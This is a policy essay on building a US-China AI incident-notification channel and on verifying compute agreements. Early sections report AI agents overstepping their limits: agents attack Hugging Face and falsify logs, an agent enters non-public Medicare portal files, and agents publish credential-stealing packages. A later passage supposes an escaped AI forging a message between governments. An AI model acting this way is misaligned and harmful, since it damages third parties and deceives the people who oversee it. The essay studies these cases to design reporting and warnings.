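Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show what the channel would have to handle. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and everyone had learned things at the same speed, the ministry would have known about the attack for at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

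| Date | What Beijing could have known | What OpenAI could have known | What Washington could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | At most, that someone was inside the ministry's network | That its exercise was running, but not that its agents were attacking a ministry | Nothing |
| 16 July | That many agents had attacked together, but not whose they were | That a ministry had reported an attack | Whatever Beijing chose to tell it |
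| 20 July | Nothing new, unless someone told it | That its own agents were responsible | Whatever OpenAI chose to tell it |

The four days from 16 to 20 July would have been the most dangerous. Beijing would have seen an attack by about 700 coordinated agents that had falsified logs, which looks much like the work of a foreign intelligence service. According to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Chinese investigators could not have recognised it from commercial use, and might have taken it for a secret government system. If Beijing had accused Washington, American officials would have checked with their own agencies and truthfully denied ordering the attack. On 20 July they would have had to explain that the agents were American. Beijing would then have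 had to decide whether to believe this second account, when the first had left out the main fact. If this had happened during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might have struck back before 20 July.

The second incident did less harm but took much longer to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said the model had entered non-public parts of a statistics service during internal training and evaluation, and that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients.

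If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, both governments might have gone 84 days without knowing about the intrusion. Or the ministry's staff might have found it in August, with no explanation. A company report on 10 September would have reached Washington ten days before Bessent met He Lifeng and two weeks before Xi's visit. Officials would have been tempted to wait until after the summit to tell Beijing. If the news had leaked before then, a minor accident would have looked like espionage that Washington had tried to hide.

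No single sign separates an accident from an attack, but several together can help:

- The agents took things of no use to a government, or ignored secret files within reach.
- The sender said in advance when the activity would stop, and it stopped then. This shows that the sender has found the source, though not that the source acted by accident.
- Records from before the dispute show what the developer had told the agents to do.
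- The same agents also hit targets in the sender's own country or in allied ones.

A capable government could stage any one of these signs, but staging all of them would be expensive. The last sign depends on a public record of earlier accidents. Beijing would find it easier to believe that an American company had lost control of its agents if it already knew about the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. This is a good reason to report even incidents that did little harm.

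### Lessons from earlier lines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after diplomatic messages had moved too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, depended on a telegraph messenger to collect his cables and could only hope that the man would not dawdle on the way. The hotline carried text because voice calls invite hasty answers and mistakes in translation. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour so that they would soon notice a dead line. During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israel mistakenly attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, so that the Soviets would not have to guess at the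 purpose of an alarming movement.

Under the accidents agreement of 1971, each side had to use the hotline to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" matters most for AI, because it meant that a side had to give warning before anyone knew the cause. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Each side had to report signs of interference with its own warning systems, so the duty to notify applied to a possible victim as well as to the country where an accident began. Ruhl proposes an AI incidents agreement on this model, which could also cover notice of large training runs.

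The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more frequent and less serious events. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other. The agreement set rules for such encounters, required the two navies to exchange information on collisions through naval attachés, and provided for a yearly review. Naval officers ran the reviews, which continued through most of the tense years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An American national security commission on AI later suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also praised the 1972 agreement as a model for the two countries.

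In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year. Their staff work around the clock and send notices in fixed formats, mostly about routine matters such as missile launches and inspections. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centers for serious cyber incidents too. Because the staff handled so many ordinary messages, they didn't need to learn the procedure during a crisis.

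A message can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI channel would need a tested route from the duty desk to the people who watch the threatened networks.

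The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the research organisation IAPS, reports that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The military telephone line, opened in 2008, went unused in 2022 during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. Setting up a call on the military line also takes 48 hours' notice, and most of the attack on Hugging Face took less time than that.

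Ruhl gives one apparent success, from 2020, when American officials learned that Beijing feared a surprise attack. The top American general, Mark Milley, reportedly used the military line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Ruhl also notes that most such contacts are classified, so failures may be overrepresented in the public record. The known cases are still discouraging for an AI incident channel, because the unanswered calls followed the kind of accident such a channel is meant for.

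### Governments must first hear from their own companies

A government can share only what it knows, which is why Triolo puts domestic reporting duties first. The Hugging Face case supports him, since even a perfect line between the two capitals would not have helped on 16 July, when Washington had nothing useful to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. The Institute for Law & AI explains that stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and that one category requires 50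 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer must judge itself. An agent that escaped and attacked a foreign ministry without hurting anyone might not qualify. Even if it did, a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

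The Institute for Law & AI recommends making events such as an autonomous cyberattack reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not harm follows. It also proposes a duty to maintain reasonable means of detecting incidents. The Medicare case shows why this duty is needed, because a company benefits from not looking for incidents when the reporting deadline starts at discovery. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

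A national reporting rule would suit the channel better than separate state rules, because the federal government would not have to wait for California to forward a report. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses the FRONTIER bill of July 2026, which would override the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois and create a confidential national mechanism open to developers and the public. The paper expresses doubt that the bill would survive review in its present form. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a mandatory American system modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. If Congress overrode the state rules without imposing a strong reporting duty of its own, the federal government would know even less about incidents than it does now.

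China has had reporting duties for longer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four. These rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network. A Chinese ministry under attack would report within hours, but a Chinese laboratory whose agent had entered an American hospital's network might see no clear duty to report, because its own network was working normally.

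American companies appear to disclose more to the public, however. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed reports on new threats involving their products. This doesn't show that Chinese firms tell their government less. Beijing may know more about incidents in China than Washington knows about incidents in the United States, even if the rest of the world learns less about the Chinese ones.

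The European experience suggests that a legal duty to report incidents helps only when its wording fits AI. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European regulator, although the law's definition of a serious incident seems to cover harm to property only if the damage is physical. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The European Commission reads the law as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading doesn't bind companies or courts.

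Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic incident reporting is weak but argue against waiting for it to mature, because the risks are growing and the channel will take time to build. They are right that building can start now, since governments can train staff, exchange keys and run tests while legislatures debate reporting rules. But neither government should promise prompt warnings until it can require its companies to report incidents promptly, because failing to give a promised warning would look like bad faith.

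### Events and thresholds

Bessent told Axios that the September talks covered uncontrolled agents and nonstate actors using AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). An article from Tsinghua CISS sorts shared risks into misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions produce events that someone can report. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or growing dependence on AI, belong in the dialogue because there is no single moment at which to send a warning.

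The experts interviewed by VOA differ on what would count as an incident. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Elmgren and Koh would count an incident only if it endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

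Chan's threshold would probably have excluded both incidents from the summer, as would Elmgren and Koh's, because nobody died and no hospital closed. Triolo's trigger would have included both, but it might also include hundreds of trivial cases a year, such as an agent that follows a link to a page its owner forgot to protect. A duty officer who receives that many notices may skim an important one.

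*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* offers a way out. Its framework sends a few kinds of event up at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, including stolen weights, a developer's loss of control and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judges other events by severity. Washington and Beijing could combine that idea with Triolo's trigger in three levels:

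| Level | Examples | Time limit for first message |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | An agent escapes a test but stays in its own country; a minor intrusion that has ended | Monthly summary |
| Urgent | Agents enter a government network or attack a company in the other country; someone steals the weights of a frontier model | Six hours |
| Immediate | Agents are inside a power grid, a hospital or a military network; the owner can't stop them | One hour, even if the cause is unknown |

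Under this scheme, the Hugging Face case would have been urgent, and so would the Medicare case until OpenAI established that the agent had seen little. A terrorist group's theft of model weights would also be urgent, though sharing intelligence on such groups would need separate arrangements.

Sisson's second category is deliberate attack. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state, since accusations would soon crowd out warnings. But in the first hours nobody knows whether an incident is hostile. The channel should therefore accept any unexplained event, as the 1971 agreement did, and hand the matter to other diplomats once the evidence points to a government.

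Any definition of an AI incident based on runaway agents would miss some of the most dangerous errors. In the spring of 2026 an American analyst's AI-assisted report wrongly claimed that a ship from China was carrying components for a nuclear weapon. American forces prepared to board the ship before learning that the report was false, according to Truthout's *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, which relays CNN's account. No AI system had attacked anyone, so Washington would have had no incident to report under such a definition. It could have used the channel to ask Beijing about the ship, though it might not have trusted the answer.

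### People at each end

Washington is 12 or 13 hours behind Beijing, so normal office hours in the two capitals never overlap, and each end needs staff at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and five or six after allowing for leave and training. With one technical officer and one diplomat who reads the other side's language on each shift, each government needs about a dozen people.

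Choosing an agency is harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who can evaluate a frontier model are not the people with the power to make decisions. In Washington, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that tests companies' models by voluntary agreement. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. Staff running the channel from CAISI would know what to ask, but they could be removed in a political quarrel. Treasury has Bessent's access to the president but few people who know AI.

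According to the Asia Society analysis, the Geneva channel disappeared after the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials staffed it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also conclude from Geneva that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. Triolo would put technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side with CAISI's support. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a diplomat is director and a serving officer is deputy. On the Chinese side, they suggest that the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has good access to the political leadership. Elmgren and Koh's proposal is the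 easiest of these to put into practice, because each pair of agencies already has most of the skills needed.

They also want civilians to run the channel, since Beijing has tended to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would also include military and cybersecurity groups. It would define terms, share information, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the two countries' consultations on military safety at sea, which have run since 1998, though China cancelled a round in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A civilian desk linked directly to the military line would let warnings through even if one of the two closed.

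Lim and Kok (2026) observe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the plans leave out companies. The engineers who can stop an agent work for OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, and relaying each question through two bureaucracies could take hours. Each desk should therefore be able to bring a company's engineer into the exchange, with an official present to decide what the engineer may disclose.

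### The first message and the deadline

In the imagined Hugging Face case, the victim would have known first, so each side has to be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. Similarly, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.

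A first message should be short, in a fixed format that both sides can read without a translator, and should separate what the sender knows from what it is still trying to find out. Two messages in July might have looked like this:

| Field | From Beijing, 16 July | From Washington, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Many automated agents attacked this ministry on 11–13 July | Agents run by an American company attacked the ministry you named |
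| Whether the sender's government ordered it | Not applicable | No |
| What the sender doesn't know | Who ran the agents, and whether any remain | Why they attacked, and whether they copied files |
| Whether it has stopped | Unclear | The company stopped the exercise at the time given; report anything later |
| Request | Ask your AI companies about the agents and have them keep their records | Keep your logs and check the listed machines |
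| Next message | Within 12 hours | Within six hours |

Washington's reply on 16 July would have mattered as much as its notice four days later. A safer reply than the natural "We did not do this" would have been that the government had ordered no such attack, did not know whether an American company was involved, and was asking all of them that day. That would still have been true on 20 July, and being asked might have led OpenAI to check its exercise sooner.

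The deadline has to allow for every step between the engineer who notices a problem and the official who reads the warning. For an urgent incident, a company could have four hours to tell its government, and the government two hours to tell the other side. The company's four hours should start when it has reason to suspect its system, even without proof. Early messages will often be wrong, so either side should be able to correct one without penalty. Otherwise, officials will wait until they are certain, and the warning will come too late.

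Six hours might be far too long if both powers had superintelligence. An escaped system could do in minutes what took the Hugging Face agents three days. The two governments could agree beforehand on signals that computers would send automatically while staff prepared an explanation. One signal might report that a laboratory had shut down a named group of agents. The signals should not trigger any military action by themselves, because a false one could then start a conflict.

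### Proof that a message is genuine

Voice cloning makes a telephone call poor evidence of who is speaking. The operators of the 1963 hotline scrambled each message with a paper tape of random characters used only once. Each government delivered the tapes for its own messages through its embassy. Both used commercially available cipher machines, so neither had to reveal how its secret codes worked.

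A modern channel could use digital signatures. Each side would keep a secret key in a device that never connected to a network, and would give the other side the matching public key in person. The device would combine the secret key with the text of a message to produce a long number, the signature. Anyone with the public key could check that the signature matched the text, but couldn't produce a valid signature for a different text. A date and serial number in the text would let the recipient recognize an old message resent by a forger.

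Signatures of this kind rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly, but a superintelligent system might find a way. It is safer to return to something like the paper tapes, where each message uses up new random digits that only the two ends hold. A forger without those digits could do little better than guess, however good it was at mathematics.

Neither method protects an office if an intruder has taken over its people or machines, and a signature can't show whether a message from that office is true. An escaped AI system might have a strong reason to send Beijing a calming message in Washington's name. Two officers should therefore have to approve each signature, and the receiving side should confirm a message by another route, such as a code word held at the embassy, before taking any irreversible action based on it.

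### Answering, and waking the leaders

Beijing's silence in past crises probably had several causes. It may have wanted to show displeasure, or its officials may not have dared to speak before the leadership settled on a position. An interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) describes China as favouring private, direct contact between the two governments when it is genuinely worried about escalation, and using multilateral meetings for publicity. If that is right, Beijing would be more likely to answer calls from a desk that kept them private than calls on a line whose use became news.

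The duty to answer should be minimal at first. An officer could acknowledge receipt within 15 minutes, without needing permission or accepting that the message was true. A technical reply could follow within six hours, even if it only listed what the officer did not yet know. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. A duty to acknowledge would go slightly further, but it would take almost no effort, and neither side could then excuse silence by saying that nobody was authorised to answer. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in *China US launch AI dialogue* that exchange on incidents must be reciprocal and that China would not accept frameworks defined by Washington alone. The two governments should therefore write the format and the levels together.

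Sisson thinks the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. If AI agents were inside a nuclear command network, for example, both presidents would need to know at once, and the desks could gather facts while they talked. For most other incidents, an early call between presidents would be a mistake, because a president who has publicly or privately denied an attack finds it hard to retract the denial, while a duty officer can simply send a correction. The desks should normally agree on the basic facts before ministers speak, and ministers should speak before presidents do.

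### What each side may keep secret

Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in a period of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. A victim mainly needs to know which machines the agents reached, when, and whether the agents have stopped, so a message can leave out the model's weights, the developer's methods and the purpose of the exercise.

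Unknown software flaws are harder to keep out of the channel. If an American AI agent got into the Chinese ministry through one, explaining how would help the ministry close the gap, but it would also give Chinese intelligence a way into every American network with the same software. Washington could tell the ministry which machines to disconnect, inform the software's maker, and explain the flaw to Beijing once a fix was available. For those few days, the ministry would have to trust the advice without a full explanation.

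Each side also has to promise limits on how it will use a report. A company that expects its warning to lead to sanctions or a criminal case in China will send as little as it can. This is why aviation regulators waive some penalties for people who report safety problems, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests similar protection for AI developers. A full amnesty would be hard to defend if AI agents had killed patients in a Chinese hospital. The two governments could instead promise not to use the report itself as evidence or publish it without consent, which would leave both free to investigate by other means.

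### How such a channel fails

Silence on the channel is the easiest failure to foresee. Early signs include missed test messages, acknowledgements that arrive only in office hours, and a technical officer's post that stays vacant. If one side suspends the channel to protest about chips or Taiwan, it has started to treat warnings as a favour it can withhold. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the two countries could easily set up the channel but questions whether they would use it effectively. Regular drills would help them find out before a crisis.

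Deception could do lasting damage to the channel. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages to the Kennedys, passed on assurances that Soviet weapons in Cuba were only defensive. After American aircraft photographed offensive missiles there, his channel was of little use. Governments would be tempted to lie through an AI channel too, because claiming that their AI agents had escaped would be a convenient way to explain a deliberate intrusion.

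A small amount of lying would make honest warnings hard to believe. Suppose China detects 100 intrusions by American AI agents over several years, 90 of them deliberate and ten accidental, and Washington promptly reports eight of the accidents. If Washington also passes off one in ten of the deliberate intrusions as accidents, Beijing receives 17 reports, of which only eight are true. If it lies about one in 50, Beijing receives about ten, of which roughly eight are true. American intelligence officers would see the benefit of each lie, while whoever had to explain the next real accident would be harder to believe. The receiver would have reason to doubt the reports if the accidents kept happening in places of interest to spies, or if the sender never handed over its records afterwards.

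Late reporting is probably the most likely failure, because it requires no bad intentions. An engineer may hope to find an innocent explanation, a company lawyer may ask for another week, and an official may prefer to wait until after a summit. The two governments should record how long every report took at each step and compare the figures every year. If reports regularly arrive after the victim or a newspaper has already found the intruder, the channel isn't giving either side any warning.

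## Checking that the other side keeps its word

An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to share. To check whether a rival is keeping a rule, each power needs evidence that doesn't depend on the rival's honesty. For rules about training AI, much of that evidence is physical, because training requires chips, buildings and electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from declarations, in which each side tells the other which large groups of chips it has and what it runs on them. A cheat has four options: lie about what a job was, declare a forbidden job and hope nobody notices, run extra work on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. A careful cheat will choose the option the inspector is least likely to catch, so if the chances of catching the four are 95, 90, 90 and 20 per cent, the arrangement has only about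 a 20 per cent chance of catching that cheat.

Hidden chips are the most likely weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that they focus more on chips already under supervision than on finding the rest.

| Method | What it can reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites drawing more than about 10 MW | In use |
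| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Available, but only with the host's help |
| Chip counts and inspections | Chips missing from declared sites | Familiar from nuclear inspection; not agreed for AI |
| Records made by the chips themselves | Which jobs a chip ran | On sale, but probably breakable |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Research |
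| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Undeclared work on declared chips | Research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Could start at short notice |
| Intelligence | Any violation, with luck | In use |

### What shows from space

Suppose one power secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs

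5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

At 1.4 kW for each chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site draws about 200 MW. Smaller runs shrink in proportion:

| Run over 100 days | Chips | Power | Visible from space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

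Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW because of the cooling. A data centre of that size fits into a building of 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers, which very few buildings that small have. At 1 MW, a data centre's chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container. The limit rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger would be difficult to conceal.

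The 10 MW limit determines which rules satellites can help check. A site just under it holds about 7,000 chips. These would need 13 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the notice threshold used earlier, but only four days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on the notice threshold but almost useless for checking the cap. The draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on tracking chips.

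A cheat could also split the 200 MW run among more than 20 small sites. Developers are getting better at training across distant sites, though the links between sites slow the work. Electricity records might expose some of these sites, since a data centre, unlike most businesses, draws nearly the same power at midnight as at noon. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and Washington can't read a Chinese utility's records unless Beijing hands them over.

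Some analysts worry about data centres on the seabed. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is still unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build them, so a government that tried would have to share the secret with outsiders.

### Counting chips

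Suppose China declares a stock of chips and has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere. An American inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. One check has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one chip missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Three hundred checks are enough to detect a loss of 1 per cent, whether the stock is 30,000 chips or three million. But 1 per cent of three million is 30,000 chips, which could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 16 months. Negotiators should therefore first decide how many missing chips would be dangerous, then work out how many checks are needed to detect that loss. If the number were 290, detecting the loss in a stock of three million with the same confidence would take about 31,000 checks.

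The first count, of chips that already exist, would be the hardest. The research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for nearly seven runs of 145,000 chips each. New chips are easier to follow because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. They could do some later checks by video, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as a relatively established method.

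A count at declared sites can still miss a large secret programme. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha while the country pursued a bomb in buildings they did not enter. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of the agency's methods could guide checks on AI. An AI agreement would need similarly wide access from the start, with a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

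### Recording what the chips do

A chip in its declared place may still be doing forbidden work. One remedy is for the chip to record its own jobs and sign each record with a secret key. Chip makers already sell versions of the security features this requires, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot to test an Anthropic model confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken them, and Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and a competitor's versions in 2024. Software updates can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

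China would also have to trust a record made by an American chip. It rebuked the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since both governments could take a sample apart before installing the rest. One such device, a network tap, copies some of the data passing between chips, and an inspector compares it with the declared job. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of tapping the link between a whole cluster and the outside world.

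Power sensors measure how hard the chips worked, so an inspector can check whether the declared jobs account for all of that work. But the measurements are imprecise. If the estimate for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is uncertain by 2 per cent, a laboratory could hide 10²⁵ FLOP within the margin of error, ten times MIRI's cap. An error of that size would matter much less for a notice threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

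The inspector can also repeat part of the training. Suppose a laboratory saves its progress 10,000 times during a run. Repeating 300 randomly chosen intervals between saves would take 3 per cent of the original computing and, as before, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a laboratory that had falsified 1 per cent of all the intervals. But a laboratory that never did the declared training might still construct intervals that reproduce correctly, so inspectors also need tests for forged code and data. Free Times reports that the company Amodo Design is developing such a method, and that another, Lucid Computing, is writing software for the chips' own security features.

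Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get round all these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western authors also call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the firm Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

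### People who know

The sampling formula also gives the chance that an insider will reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. If AI took over most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

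The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a state can choose loyal staff, watch them and tell each one very little. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people on a secret programme to make them. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

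An agreement could make employees more likely to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, part of what their employer has declared, and having all of them meet regularly with inspectors so that going doesn't attract suspicion. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress protect whistleblowers at American AI companies, which would be useful even without a treaty.

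Amodei wants evaluators inside laboratories, where they would be additional witnesses with the same access as employees. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but that Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory. The binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so they might not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for itself.

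Intelligence agencies can look for cheating without anyone's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspectors. But a government that publishes its evidence may expose the spy or the intercepted cable that supplied it. If the government has a right to inspect suspicious sites, it can send inspectors instead of publishing the evidence.

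### Forty years to the first inspections

The United States first proposed international inspection of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, and in 1955 Khrushchev dismissed Eisenhower's proposal for mutual flights over military sites as spying. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that by early 1963 the two sides were close enough to agreeing on a complete nuclear test ban that they were arguing over the number of inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate.

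The 1972 missile agreements relied on satellites for verification, which needed no one's consent. On-site inspection began with a 1986 European agreement on military exercises and expanded to missiles with the 1987 treaty that scrapped intermediate-range ones. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and neither team had to watch how the other country built its missiles.

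Better instruments had helped, but the main change was that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections his predecessors had refused. Such access is easy to lose. Inspections under the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

Washington and Beijing may not have 40 years to work out how to check on each other. They could begin as the missile negotiators did, with rules that satellites can check, and post inspectors at the gates of data centres before asking for access to the computers. A recorder on a cluster's external cable would be similar to the inspection post at Votkinsk, since it can show what goes in and out without necessarily revealing what happens inside. The two governments could test one before they have a treaty, using an old cluster that holds no secrets.

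### Secrets and targets

Anyone who inspects a data centre to check whether its owner kept a rule also learns other things about it. War on the Rocks compares AI with missiles and biotechnology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it is full of legitimate trade secrets. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but it may serve a chatbot company, a weapons laboratory and an intelligence agency in the same week.

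A list of clusters would also give targets to a side considering sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both also had submarines that the other couldn't find, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Disclosure would reveal least about the largest sites, since any data centre above 10 MW is probably on the rival's maps already. An agreement could require exact addresses for those and let inspectors see the smaller ones only when they have a reason to ask.

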